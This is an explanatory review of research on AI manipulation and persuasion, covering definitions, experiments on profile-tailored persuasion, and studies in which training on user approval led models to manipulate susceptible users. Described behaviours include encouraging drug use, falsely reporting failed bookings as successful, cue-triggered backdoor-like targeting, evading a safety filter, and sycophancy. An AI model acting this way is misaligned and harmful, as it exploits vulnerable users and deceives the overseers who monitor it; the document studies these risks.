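(b) is more likely to count as manipulation under this definition than under the endorsement test. Susser and colleagues consider it plausibly manipulative for a cafeteria to put healthy food at eye level, because the arrangement works through a bias and outside people's awareness. A nutrition label does neither. If the borrower tends to choose from the top of a list, putting the cheapest loan first resembles the cafeteria's arrangement. Adding "these are in order of total cost" makes it more like the label. She might endorse the order in either case. But Susser and colleagues hold that manipulation harms a person's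 decision-making even when it benefits her, and that the benefit may sometimes justify the harm.

In *Autonomy and online manipulation*, Klenk and Hancock reply that someone can be manipulated while remaining fully autonomous, so a claim that technology has reduced people's autonomy needs empirical evidence. Their objection leaves the definition usable, but it means that finding manipulation isn't enough to establish a loss of autonomy.

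Covertness is also an awkward criterion for language models. Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) note in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* that people may be unaware of how a system decides, how its developers trained it, or even that it is operating, and that it's unclear which of these matters. If influence is covert whenever the user doesn't know about the user model, nearly all tailoring to an inferred profile is covert. Yet the borrower can see the words "apply tonight". Franklin, Tomei and Gorman (2023) accept in *Strengthening the EU AI Act* that covertness is a good proxy for manipulation, but warn that relying on it can backfire. The best defence of the criterion is that (d) conceals a strategy, because the borrower sees the urging but not that the assistant timed it to her worry. Even if (a) is also covert, it doesn't count as manipulation, because manipulation must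 also exploit a weakness and (a) doesn't.

### Incentive, intent and harm

Carroll and colleagues offer no single definition of manipulation. They treat covertness as one of four axes, alongside incentive, intent and harm.

A system has an incentive for some behaviour if that behaviour increases its reward in training. To check for an incentive to influence a person's state of mind, one can draw a causal diagram and look for a path from the system's output, through that state of mind, to the reward. If a developer rewards the system for completed loan applications, such a path exists because the system's answer increases the borrower's worry, and the worry makes her apply. But a model may never learn to act on an incentive, and it may also pressure the borrower without one, by imitating sales copy from its training text.

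Carroll and colleagues say that a system intends a behaviour if we can understand the system as reasoning or planning about how the behaviour affects some objective. This definition doesn't require a human-like mind and is meant to separate systematic patterns from accidents. One test they discuss is whether a system would act differently if its actions had different effects. Researchers could, for instance, train a second copy of the refinancing assistant with simulated borrowers who give up if it presses them when they are worried. If this copy learned to wait until they were calm, that would suggest that the timing serves the goal of getting applications. If it kept pressing worried borrowers, imitation would be a likelier explanation.

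Most proposed definitions of intent require knowing what a model is aiming at and what it expects to happen, and Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that there is no consensus on how to measure this. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) suggests either attributing intent based on what the designers wanted or what the product is for, or setting intent aside and asking whether the harm was foreseeable, as in negligence. A lender that watched its assistant push frightened people into expensive loans couldn't then excuse itself by saying that software has no intentions. But if intent were dropped entirely, a system trying out random actions during training would count as manipulative whenever it happened to hit on a harmful one.

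Judging harm requires comparing the outcome with an alternative. By one definition that Carroll and colleagues cite, an action harms a person if she would have been better off overall without it. With (c), the borrower may be worse off than with the full list but better off than with no assistant. Carroll and colleagues suggest asking people beforehand what influence they want and afterwards whether they approve of the change. The influence may have produced the later approval, so the earlier answer seems the safer guide.

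### Who sets the limits

Jin and colleagues draw on three traditions in moral philosophy to ask three questions about a particular use of an attribute. Does the tailored answer do more good than the untailored one, for whom, and over what period? Does using the attribute break a law or regulation? Do people accept the practice after public discussion, and has the provider told users about it and asked for their consent? They also count the absence of a desirable adaptation as a failure, so an assistant that recommended loans a borrower could never get would be misaligned too. When the three questions have different answers, they leave the decision to case-by-case discussion.

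In Kirk and colleagues' framework, governments or international bodies set limits that nobody can override, providers add their own rules, and users adjust what remains. For the refinancing assistant, a public rule could forbid (d), a provider could require the assistant to disclose when it shortens a list, and the user could choose simple language herself. The framework is designed for personalisation that learns from a user's feedback. It works less well for silent inference, because a user can't adjust an adaptation she doesn't know about.

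### Where the verdict depends on the test

| Response | Informed endorsement | Counterfactual fairness for income | Hidden exploitation of a weakness | The four axes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Simpler language | Probably passes | Fails | Passes | Covert, with little sign of the rest |
| (b) Cheaper options first | Passes if she knows what "cheaper" means | Fails | Passes if the answer explains the order | Incentive if the provider earns more from the top loan |
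| (c) Fewer options | Depends on what is missing | Fails | Depends on why it is missing | Covert, and harmful if a better loan is missing |
| (d) Timed pressure | Fails | Fails if low income causes the worry | Fails if intended | Covert timing and likely harm; incentive and intent depend on training |

Response (d) does worst overall, but its failure on counterfactual fairness is somewhat incidental, because an assistant can manipulate all its users while treating them equally. Suppose the assistant pressures every worried user, rich or poor. A matched-pair test that changes the income cue but keeps the worry would show no difference. The full formula would show one only because a richer user would have had less to worry about.

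By contrast, (a) and (b) fail counterfactual fairness even when they help the user. Someone who thinks income is a legitimate basis for financial advice will discount that failure for (b), but it is harder to discount for (a) because the user's income is such weak evidence of what she understands.

The verdict on (c) depends most on facts outside the conversation. Leaving out the three loans saves her some failed applications if no lender would approve her for them, but it costs her money if one of them is a credit-union loan at half the interest rate.

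## Whether tailoring makes a model more persuasive

When an assistant urges a worried borrower to apply tonight, it may persuade her because it has inferred that she is worried, or the same words may work about as well on anyone. If models persuade mostly by means that don't depend on the user's traits, a model with no user profile could do most of the harm, and hiding her traits from it would do little to protect her.

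### What to compare with what

Suppose people rate their agreement with a policy at 50 out of 100. After talking to a model that argues for the policy, they rate it at 58. If the model also receives each person's age, politics and personality, they rate it at 59. The model with the profile has moved people by 9 points, but the profile accounts for only one of them. Researchers have to compare the same model with and without the profile to measure that one point, and some of the best-known studies make a different comparison.

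In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (2025), Salvi and colleagues had 900 people debate controversial issues with GPT-4 or another person. In some debates, GPT-4 had demographic information about its opponent. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues, 2026) reports that the odds of persuasion were 81.2% higher for GPT-4 with this information than for a human without it. It also quotes a success rate of 64.4%, which is the same result expressed as a probability (odds of 1.812 to 1).

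This comparison replaces a human with GPT-4 and also adds a profile, so the 81.2% can't by itself show what effect the profile had. Eder, Lechner and Jakesch (2026), in *Effects of Personality- and Opinion-Alignment in Human-AI Interaction*, nevertheless interpret the debates as showing that the profile made GPT-4 significantly more effective.

Pooling studies that compare models with humans doesn't isolate the effect of tailoring. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined seven studies with 17,422 participants and found no clear difference between models and humans. Models were more persuasive by 0.02 standard deviations, with a 95% interval from −0.048 to 0.093. Only the GPT-4 debates used personalization, so we can learn almost nothing about profiles from the average. The comparison with humans is also out of date,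 since the search for studies ended in May 2025.

More recent models have outperformed professional persuaders. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), researchers from the UK's AI Security Institute and Oxford compared AI with 19 professional canvassers, who had held a median of about 10,000 canvassing conversations. AI changed attitudes by 5.9 percentage points more than the canvassers did (95% interval 4.3 to 7.5). In a test with real money, Claude Opus 4.6 raised the share of a £1 bonus that people donated by 21.3 percentage points, 14.7 points more than the canvassers did (11.3 to 18.1). The researchers had instructed the model to follow a single strategy, called "impact-efficacy" information. It achieved this result without instructions to tailor its case, though it may still have adapted to what each person wrote.

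### The largest test

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, made the comparison that isolates the effect of the profile. They had 76,977 British adults each talk to one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a political position from 0 to 100, talked to a model that was trying to change their minds, and rated it again. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average.

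The researchers randomly varied whether a model had information about the participant, and they supplied it in three ways:

- They put the participant's first rating, and the participant's written explanation of it, into the model's prompt.
- They trained models on earlier conversations, about half of which came with this information and nine further facts, such as age, gender, party and trust in AI.
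- They trained a second model to predict which of at least 12 candidate replies would persuade best, and gave it the same information for half of the participants.

Across all three methods, personalization added 0.43 percentage points (95% interval 0.22 to 0.64). It never added more than one point with any method in any of the three studies. Other changes did much more:

| Change | Added persuasion, in percentage points |
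|---|---|
| Giving the model information about the user | 0.43 |
| Training a model with ten times the computing power | 1.59 |
| Telling the model to argue with facts and evidence | 2.29 |
| Letting a second model choose the replies of open-source models | 2.32 |
| Using the March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of the August 2024 version | 3.50 |

The average condition moved people by 9.4 points, so the profile contributed about a twentieth of the effect. The amount of information the models supplied explains an estimated 44% of the variation in persuasion between conditions. Each additional checkable claim was associated with a gain of 0.30 points, so a profile added about as much as one or two extra claims. The claims didn't have to suit the reader, and many weren't true. When the researchers told the newer GPT-4o to argue with facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78%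 under other instructions.

Two of the eight strategies that Hackenburg and colleagues tested are forms of tailoring. In "moral reframing", the model connects its argument to the listener's core values. In "deep canvassing", it draws out the listener's views before it argues. Both were significantly less persuasive than simply telling the model to be as persuasive as possible. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of tailoring, because questions about someone's values take up turns that the model could have used to present facts. But it does suggest that attention to the listener doesn't make up for presenting fewer facts.

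These results concern political opinions, and the newest models in the experiment date from spring 2025. A stronger model might make better use of a profile, but the improvement would have to be large for the profile to matter as much as a change in the prompt.

### Why smaller experiments disagree

An effect of 0.43 points is nearly impossible to detect in an experiment of ordinary size. For two equal groups, a common rule of thumb gives the number of people needed in each as

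n ≈ 16σ²/δ²

where δ is the true difference and σ is the standard deviation of the outcome. This gives an 80% chance of a statistically significant result. Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Puppet Master*, found that people's changes of belief after a conversation had a standard deviation of about 22 points. With σ = 22 and δ = 0.43, the formula requires about 42,000 people in each group.

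With 300 people in each group, the estimate would have to reach about 3.5 points, eight times the true value, to be statistically significant. Small experiments on a small effect will therefore mostly miss it, and the few that detect it will greatly exaggerate it. Designs that show each person several conditions need fewer people but have the same problem.

This may explain part of the disagreement in the literature, but the experiments also differ in what they compare. In *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*, Matz and colleagues (2024) ran four studies with 1,788 participants, in which ChatGPT wrote short messages to match people's personality or political ideology. According to *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), people found these messages significantly more persuasive than non-personalized ones, and the messages also had significantly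 more influence on outcomes such as willingness to pay.

*Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models* (Hackenburg and Margetts, 2024) used messages of similar length, about 200 words, on issues such as NATO and renewable energy. It is usually cited as a null result for microtargeting, the tailoring of political messages to individuals. Shen and colleagues describe its results as mixed gains over generic messages that were already persuasive. Almost any extra guidance to the writer can improve a weak generic message, but a profile can add little to one that already contains the best arguments.

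A message tailored to a profile can also fail to persuade. Dalmiere and colleagues planned an experiment assuming effects like those in the GPT-4 debates, which they converted to 0.33 standard deviations. They gave 835 Americans texts on ten divisive issues, and every model tailored its texts to the reader's profile. GPT-4's texts changed attitudes no more than a neutral text did (a difference of −0.01 standard deviations). A smaller model did better after training on persuasive arguments. No model wrote without a profile, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of tailoring. Readers also couldn't reply to the texts, and in experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive in conversation than in a single written message.

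Advertising research has a similar gap. In *LLM-Generated Ads*, Meguellati, Civelli and colleagues (2025) had language models and human experts write advertisements for open or neurotic personalities. The 400 participants liked both about equally (51.1% preferred the models' versions). In a second study with 800 people, the advertisements used general appeals such as authority and scarcity, and 59.1% preferred the models' versions. Both studies compare models with humans, and neither result includes a generic advertisement for comparison, so they don't show what the tailoring achieved or whether general appeals work better.

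### When the profile is wrong

In most of these experiments, participants supplied the information about themselves. An inferred profile will often be wrong, and an appeal based on a wrong profile could persuade less than a generic one.

*Prosocial Persuasion at Scale* (Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg, 2026) tested whether tailoring makes appeals more persuasive, with 658 Americans in one experiment and 642 in another. Each participant saw six short social-media appeals for cancer charities and could divide a ten-cent bonus between the charities and themselves. GPT-4.5 wrote half of the appeals and people wrote the rest. Some were generic, and some were tailored to the participant's age, gender, politics and religiosity. Others were tailored to the opposite profile, so an older, religious, right-leaning man might see an appeal meant for a young, secular, left-leaning woman.

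The two experiments differ on how much a wrong profile reduces donations. In the first, correctly tailored appeals brought no significant gain over generic ones, but among people who gave anything, they received 3.8 percentage points more of the donated money than wrongly tailored ones (95% interval 0.3 to 7.3). In the second, an average appeal with the correct profile received 13.7% of the bonus, a generic one 11.1%, and one with the wrong profile 11.0%. Compared with a generic appeal, the correct profile added about a quarter of a cent and the wrong one made almost no difference.

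Participants' ratings were more consistent. In the second experiment, they rated GPT-4.5's generic appeals at 4.94 out of 7 for persuasiveness, its correctly tailored ones at 4.93 and its wrongly tailored ones at 4.55. The first experiment showed the same pattern. Wrong profiles did not significantly affect the ratings of appeals written by people, perhaps because GPT-4.5 relied on the profile more than people did, which made the mismatch easier to notice.

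Whether a persuader should act on an uncertain guess depends on these gains and losses. If a correct profile gains G, a wrong one loses L, and p is the probability that the profile is correct, then tailoring pays on average when

p > L / (G + L)

For donations in the second experiment, G is 2.6 points and L is 0.1, so a guess that is right 4% of the time would be accurate enough to justify tailoring. For the ratings of GPT-4.5's appeals, G is roughly zero and L is 0.39, so no guess would be accurate enough. From the same experiment, a charity would conclude that it should tailor its appeals to a guess if it tracked donations, but not if it tracked ratings.

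Real errors are also less extreme. If a model guessed each of the four attributes correctly 80% of the time, and its errors were independent, it would get all four right for 41% of people and all four wrong for fewer than one in 500. Most profiles would be partly correct, a case Caffier and colleagues didn't test. In a conversation, the user can also object to a wrong assumption, and the model can drop it.

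### Being impressed and being persuaded

People can find a message persuasive without changing their minds. In the experiment by Eder and colleagues, 1,000 people discussed a topic with a version of GPT-5 that had a randomly assigned opinion and personality. They rated the model as more trustworthy, competent and persuasive when it shared their opinion. Matching their personality had little or no effect, and introverts trusted the introverted version less. But people can easily call a model persuasive when it argues for something they already believe. A persuader also can't share the opinion it is trying to change.

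Actions are harder to fake than stated beliefs. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) linked each political issue to a real British petition and recorded both what people did and what they said they believed. The donation experiments also measured actions, although giving away part of a small bonus is much easier than taking out a loan.

Shen and colleagues, at MIT and Carnegie Mellon, measured how people's beliefs changed in settings closer to ordinary chatbot use. Their dataset, PUPPET, contains conversations between GPT-4o and 1,035 people in the United States and Britain. Each participant chose an everyday question, such as whether to start investing, and filled in a questionnaire about their life, personality and values. They then rated a related belief from 0 to 100. For the investing question, the belief was that investing more money is generally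 beneficial even when the risk is high. After five to ten exchanges with GPT-4o, they rated it again. In four of the six conditions, GPT-4o had a hidden aim that was either harmful or beneficial to the user. In half of the conditions, it had the participant's profile.

Ratings changed by 15.7 points on average, counting shifts towards and away from the advice alike. The reported effect size implies a net change of only about 3 points across all conditions. Still, participants had about twice the odds of moving towards the harmful belief when GPT-4o had the hidden aim of promoting it.

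The researchers checked whether existing tools for detecting manipulation could identify the conversations that had changed people most. Eight of the nine scores had no significant correlation with the size of the change. The exception, a general rating of persuasiveness, had a correlation of 0.137. The tools were built to recognise manipulative language, so they can't be expected to predict changes that include ordinary wavering and movement in the wrong direction. Still, readers of a transcript shouldn't assume that manipulative wording worked, or that its absence means the conversation was harmless.

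Language models did better when asked to predict a participant's final rating from the first rating and the conversation. The correlation between predicted and actual change ranged from 0.38 to 0.46 across four models. Adding the participant's demographics and personality barely helped. GPT-4o's correlation fell from 0.460 to 0.453, and only DeepSeek-V3.1 improved noticeably, from 0.384 to 0.424. Either these traits have little to do with who gives in to an argument, or the models fail to use them. A profile that doesn't help predict persuasion could still help someone choose what to say.

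Over several days, a profile might persuade people indirectly, by making them trust the assistant or tell it more. Akbulut and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, had 992 people seek relationship advice from a language model on five consecutive days. One group's model kept no information between sessions, another received summaries of the earlier conversations, and a third received a summary of a long survey about the user. How close people felt to the model, and how competent they found it, depended more on repeated use than on personalization. The personalized groups differed in how they sought advice and shared information. The experiment didn't test whether sharing more made anyone easier to persuade, though it would give a persuader more information to use. The researchers designed the experiment to detect effects of at least 0.30 standard deviations, so it could easily have missed smaller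 ones.

### Profiles that a model infers by itself

None of these experiments compares a model that silently inferred a profile from ordinary conversation with the same model when it couldn't do so. In nearly all of the tests of profiles, the researchers collected the information and gave it to the model:

| Experiment | Source of the profile | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Salvi and colleagues | Demographics from participants | Agreement after a debate |
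| Matz and colleagues | Surveys | Ratings, willingness to pay |
| Hackenburg and colleagues | Surveys and written explanations | Political attitudes |
| Caffier and colleagues | Survey, or its opposite | Donations, likes, ratings |
| Shen and colleagues | Questionnaire | Beliefs |
| Akbulut and colleagues | Survey, or summaries of earlier chats | Closeness, reliance, disclosure |

The experiment closest to silent inference used sensors. In *Sensed but Not Told* (Wei, Qu and colleagues, 2026), 24 people argued with GPT-4 Turbo while wearing a virtual-reality headset that could measure their heart rate and pupil size. In some conversations, the model received these measurements, inferred the person's state from them and adapted its tone without saying so. In the first two conversations, before participants knew that the model could receive such data, they rated it 1.42 points more persuasive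 on a seven-point scale when it had the data (95% interval 0.66 to 2.17). Over all four conversations, including two after the researchers revealed the sensing, opinions moved 0.57 points further towards the model's position when it had the data (0.06 to 1.07).

On a scale from 0 to 100, that would be a gain of about 9.5 points, over 20 times the effect that Hackenburg and colleagues found for personalization. A person's changing mood may well be more useful to a persuader than their age or party. But the estimate comes from only 24 people, small samples often exaggerate effects, and the interval nearly reaches zero.

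The model received the measurements together with instructions to infer the person's state and choose a tone, so either could have caused the effect. In a preliminary test, Wei and colleagues separated the two and asked judges whether the replies adapted to emotion. The judges saw adaptation in 99.6% of cases when the model had both, 15.1% when it had only the instructions and 2.8% when it had only the measurements. The measurements made almost no visible difference without instructions to use them, but heart rates are unusual in a prompt, and a model may respond much more readily to a user who writes that she can't sleep.

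The large experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues has the opposite limitation. Even without a profile, the models were talking to people who might reveal their politics or age within a few messages. The 0.43 points therefore measure how much survey data add to whatever a model has already inferred, and the inference itself could have a larger effect.

In the same experiments, some participants read a fixed 200-word message instead of having a conversation. A conversation with the same model moved people further than the message did, by 2.94 points for GPT-4o and 3.60 points for GPT-4.5. These gains include everything that a conversation adds, such as more facts, answers to objections and anything the model infers about the person. Unless some other feature of conversation makes models less persuasive, silent inference can account for at most about 3 or 4 points here, and probably much less.

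That limit is an average for British adults discussing politics. It may not hold for a borrower who is losing sleep over her debts, and even a very small average is compatible with a large effect on a few people. Tailoring that moved one person in ten by 4.3 points and no one else would also produce an average of 0.43, and a model that had learned in training to identify such people could target them.

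## How training on user approval can produce targeted manipulation

A model can learn, without anyone intending it, to single out susceptible users, meaning people who can be led to approve of or act on a response that harms them. When paid raters judge the answers, the model usually has no information about who will rate a particular one, so it can only learn what pleases raters on average. When the developer trains on users' clicks, the rater is the person who wrote the message, so anything the model infers about her can help it get her approval.

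In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested the effects of training on user approval. Their experiment is still the main evidence on the question, although all its users were simulated.

### Learning from thumbs up and thumbs down

The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that had already been through safety training. They had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write about 130,000 opening situations and then repeated a cycle:

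1. The model talks to thousands of simulated users.
2. A second language model, playing the user, rates each reply from 1 to 10.
3. The best-rated sixteenth of the conversations count as thumbs up, and the worst-rated sixteenth as thumbs down.
4. The researchers train the model on both groups, and the updated model begins the next round.

The training method is a version of Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, or KTO. Many earlier methods need pairs of answers to the same message, with a label for the better one. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, needed only a "good" or "bad" label on each answer, which is roughly what a thumbs button provides. For an answer y to a message x, KTO computes

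r = log [π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)]

Here π is the probability that the model in training gives to the answer, and π₀ is the probability that a fixed reference copy gives to it. Training then tries to increase

σ(β(r − z)) for a thumbs-up answer, and σ(β(z − r)) for a thumbs-down answer.

The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, β controls how quickly it levels off, and z measures how far the model has drifted overall from the reference copy. If the model makes liked answers more likely in some crude way, z also rises and the training objective does not improve. According to Ethayarajh and colleagues, the model therefore has to learn exactly what made an answer desirable.

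Williams and colleagues got similar results, though more slowly and less reliably, from a method that trains only on the best-rated conversations, so the results don't depend on KTO.

### What the model learned in four tasks

In the first runs, every simulated user rewarded harmful behaviour.

- **Therapy-talk:** The user describes a temptation, such as gambling or violence, and wants encouragement. The model learned to give it. When a pharmacist with a gambling habit wondered about selling medicine from her pharmacy, the model called the plan clever and advised her on keeping it hidden.
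- **Booking-assistance:** The booking tool always fails, and the user can't see the error. The model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, or to talk the user out of the trip.
- **Action-advice:** The user is unsure about trying something risky, such as smoking. The model learned to leave out the drawbacks. Simulated users who took the risk had a good experience and then gave higher ratings, an assumption that the researchers themselves call unrealistic.
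- **Political-questions:** The model inferred the user's politics from the question and learned to agree strongly, even with extreme views.

These behaviours appeared within a few rounds of training. Harmful behaviour also increased in Google's Gemma 2 models, including the largest, which has 27 billion parameters.

### When only 2% of users are susceptible

Most people who ask a therapist for help with an addiction don't want to be encouraged to continue it. Williams and colleagues therefore repeated the therapy-talk experiment with a mixture of users. Each conversation began with notes in the style of stored memory, giving the user's name, job, problem and character traits. The traits of susceptible users implied gullibility or dependence on the chatbot, while those of the other users implied independence. The model playing the user received matching instructions, so that only susceptible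 users approved of harmful encouragement.

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, a model trained on user feedback learned to encourage harmful behaviour in susceptible users, even when they made up only 2% of users, while giving the other 98% appropriate advice. A forum post of the same title by the researchers adds that the rate of harmful replies to susceptible users hardly depended on how rare those users were.

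In one test, changing the notes about a user was enough to change the model's advice. The researchers gave a model trained with 10% susceptible users two versions of the same restaurant owner, who had been off methamphetamine for three days and was afraid of losing his job. The model told him to take a small dose when the notes described him as overly dependent on the chatbot, but suggested exercise and meditation when they described him as open to other ways of managing stress.

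The way the researchers chose training examples may have made it easier for the model to learn from a small minority of users. If the ranking covers all conversations at once, as their pseudocode suggests, and harmful replies to the 2% earn the highest ratings, those users could supply almost a third of the positive examples. The researchers argue in the forum post, however, that the number of examples matters more than the share. A service with ten million rated conversations would have 10,000 from a group that made up one in a thousand. *LLM Hypnosis* (2025) showed that a small amount of malicious feedback from ordinary users was enough to spread false information through a model's responses, although that attack didn't target particular users.

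A model can learn to target susceptible users from a cue that has nothing to do with their weakness. In a follow-up where half the users were susceptible, the notes differed only in saying that susceptible users liked red and the others liked blue. The model learned the harmful behaviour faster than it had from notes about gullibility, perhaps because calling someone gullible had made it more careful at first. Williams and colleagues compare this to a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular cue switches on. They didn't examine activations, so it's unclear whether the model represented anyone as susceptible. An auditor who searched this model's activations for "gullible user" might find nothing, because a representation of "likes red" would be enough to trigger the behaviour.

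### Why a user model makes targeting pay

This illustration uses invented numbers and simpler rewards than the ratings in the experiment. Suppose that 200 of 10,000 users are susceptible. A harmful reply earns +1 from a susceptible user and −1 from anyone else, and an ordinary reply earns 0. A model that gave everyone the harmful reply would lose 9,600 points.

Suppose a cue appears in the messages of 90% of susceptible users, and the model gives the harmful reply only when it detects the cue. Whether this raises overall user approval depends on how often the cue also appears in other users' messages.

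| | Cue wrongly flags 1% of others | Cue wrongly flags 2% of others |
|---|---|---|
| Susceptible users flagged | 180 | 180 |
| Other users flagged | 98 | 196 |
| Chance that a flagged user is susceptible | 65% | 48% |
| Total reward from harmful replies | +82 | −16 |

The break-even rule is the same as for the charity appeals. If gains and losses are equal in size, targeting flagged users produces a net gain on average when more than half of them are susceptible.

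A second message can make up for a cue that is too weak on its own. If it contained another cue, independent of the first and with the same error rates, a user who showed both would have about a 98% probability of being susceptible, even if each cue wrongly flagged 2% of users who were not. Williams and colleagues found a similar effect when they removed the notes and made the opening messages hard to tell apart. The model distinguished the two kinds of user poorly after one message but reliably after two.

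KTO offers some protection when the model can't tell users apart. Ethayarajh and colleagues prove that if people disagree about two answers to the same message, KTO in its standard setting shifts the model towards the answer the majority prefers. But a cue makes the messages different, and most users who send the 65% cue are susceptible.

The base rate also limits what one follow-up experiment can show. Half the users were susceptible and all of them began with identical messages, so the model had to infer who was susceptible from the rest of the conversation. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with susceptible users and 20% of those with others, so most of the harmful conversations were with susceptible users. With the same error rates and only 2% susceptible users, 93% of the harmful conversations would be with users who weren't susceptible, and training would strongly discourage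 the behaviour. The headline result at 2% therefore depends heavily on notes that stated the user's character.

### Why standard tests missed it

Williams and colleagues gave their trained models two tests of sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear) and one of toxic language. One sycophancy test checks whether a model changes its answers to quiz questions when the user suggests an answer. The other checks whether it gives warmer feedback on a poem or an argument when the user claims to like the work. The therapy model trained with 2% susceptible users scored no differently from the original model on these tests.

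The test questions contained nothing to suggest a dependent user, so they didn't trigger the behaviour. Adding the cue to the questions should help reveal it, and one of the researchers guessed in the comments on the forum post that the scores would then look much worse. But a tester would first have to know the cue, which might be a favourite colour. Real conversations would contain the cue, but a small sample could easily include no susceptible users.

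### Two attempts to prevent it

The researchers first tried mixing in safety data, meaning existing collections of human judgements about harmful and harmless answers. Even when this data made up 75% of the training mix, it did little to reduce harmful replies in therapy-talk. But it improved the model's scores on the standard tests, which could make a developer more confident in a model that was still harmful.

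*Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) returned to three of the four tasks. Two of them had included only users who reward harm, so it added users who don't. It concludes that safety training affects harmful behaviour, but that whether it increases or reduces that behaviour depends on the design of the environment. A developer therefore can't assume that more safety training will help.

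The second attempt used GPT-4o-mini to filter out harmful conversations before training. This often reduced the harm, but it failed in two ways. In therapy-talk, the filter recognised most of the harmful conversations, but the model became harmful anyway. It seems to have learned from the remaining borderline conversations that slightly more encouragement earned slightly more approval, and then taken this much further. By the end of training, the filter was rejecting nearly all of the model's conversations. The same filter would have worked fairly well if it had blocked replies before they reached the user.

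In the booking-assistance task, the filter stopped the model from falsely claiming that bookings had succeeded. The model learned to discourage users from booking instead, and the filter missed most of these cases, even though the researchers had told it that users couldn't see the errors and that hiding them was deceptive.

Better filters may be possible. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Customer Never Sees the Goal*, collected 619,600 replies from 15 models, many of which had a hidden instruction to steer a customer towards one option. They tested whether software could distinguish sales pressure that exploited something the customer had disclosed from other sales pressure. Language models with no special training for the task averaged at most 62% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. A detector trained on labelled examples, which read both the customer's message and the reply,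 averaged 83%.

That detector missed more cases when the customer really had disclosed a vulnerability, perhaps because comforting a worried person and exploiting their worry take many of the same words. It also did worse on kinds of vulnerability absent from its training. Using the detector as a filter might therefore push a model towards exploiting the vulnerabilities that the detector misses. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a similar risk, that attempts to train models to be truthful can end up rewarding deception that is harder to detect.

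### How the written reasoning changed

Williams and colleagues also asked the therapy model to write out its reasoning before it replied, which it had never done during training on user feedback. In its reasoning, the model almost always presented the harmful advice as good for the user. In one extreme test, according to the notes, thousands of doctors were certain the user would die painfully if he took methamphetamine. The model advised him against it in only one of 20 responses, and in one of the others it reasoned that the doctors were wrong.

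The researchers call this "RL-induced motivated reasoning" (RL stands for reinforcement learning), after the human habit of finding arguments for what people already want to do. In rare cases, the reasoning was openly exploitative and mentioned keeping power over the user.

The text about control in those rare cases is weak evidence that the model intends to manipulate. The prompt had told the model to keep asking itself why it had each goal until it reached a root motivation. Also, a model's written reasoning may not describe the computation behind its answer. For the same reason, a developer shouldn't be reassured by reasoning that is only about the user's well-being.

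### Do simulated users matter?

An obvious objection is that none of the feedback came from real people. Language models wrote the users' backgrounds and supplied the ratings, under instructions that specified which users wanted encouragement.

Williams and colleagues reply that the simulation only has to be realistic for a small minority of users, because that is enough to produce targeted manipulation. Some real users like validation, judge a reply before its consequences arrive, or can't see what the assistant did on their behalf. Williams and colleagues also cite a study by Wen and colleagues in which models trained with RLHF learned to mislead human raters about whether their answers were correct. Repeating the simulated experiment on real people with addictions would be expensive and hard to justify ethically.

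This is a good reply to the objection that susceptible users don't exist, but it is weaker evidence that training would find them. In the illustration above, targeting no longer increases overall reward when the share of other people wrongly flagged rises from 1% to 2%. The simulation's design also largely determined how clear the cues were, and real users may click inconsistently or not at all.

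Simulated users can also differ from people in manner. *PRISM-X* (2026), which compares the two in experiments on personalised training, found that people were less sycophantic than the models they talked to, while simulated users were more sycophantic and became more so as the conversation went on. They could therefore approve of replies too readily. This matters less for therapy-talk, where the simulated user rates only a single reply.

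### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Evidence from deployment suggests that approval from real users can push a model in a harmful direction. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that made it flatter users, validate their doubts, fuel their anger and urge them towards impulsive actions. The rollout finished on Friday 25 April. OpenAI changed the system prompt late on Sunday to limit the effects and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

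OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. In its early assessment, OpenAI thought that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Automated tests had generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update anyway.

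The episode fits the first half of what Williams and colleagues found, because training on approval made a model more agreeable in harmful ways and the usual checks didn't catch it. OpenAI had changed several things at once, so we can't tell from the episode how much the clicks contributed. There is also no evidence of targeting. The closest is OpenAI's remark that stored memory sometimes made the sycophancy worse, though the company said it had no evidence of a broad effect.

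OpenAI noticed this problem within days. If the change had affected only 2% of users and they had liked it, a trial measuring average approval would probably have shown a small improvement.

In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI admitted focusing too much on short-term feedback and promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. That should help users who come to regret advice they liked. It would help less when a user grows more dependent on the assistant and stays satisfied, a problem that also arises with companion apps that seek engagement.

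### Newer models can target without this training

Current models can already exploit a weakness that a user discloses if they are instructed to promote a particular option. Jiang and colleagues first recorded which of two options each model recommended to a customer, then secretly instructed it to promote the other one. In one case, an airline customer choosing between a $150 voucher and a $420 refund mentioned that money was extremely tight. The model recommended the refund all 20 times without the instruction, but when told to promote the voucher, it cited her lack of money as a reason to take it.

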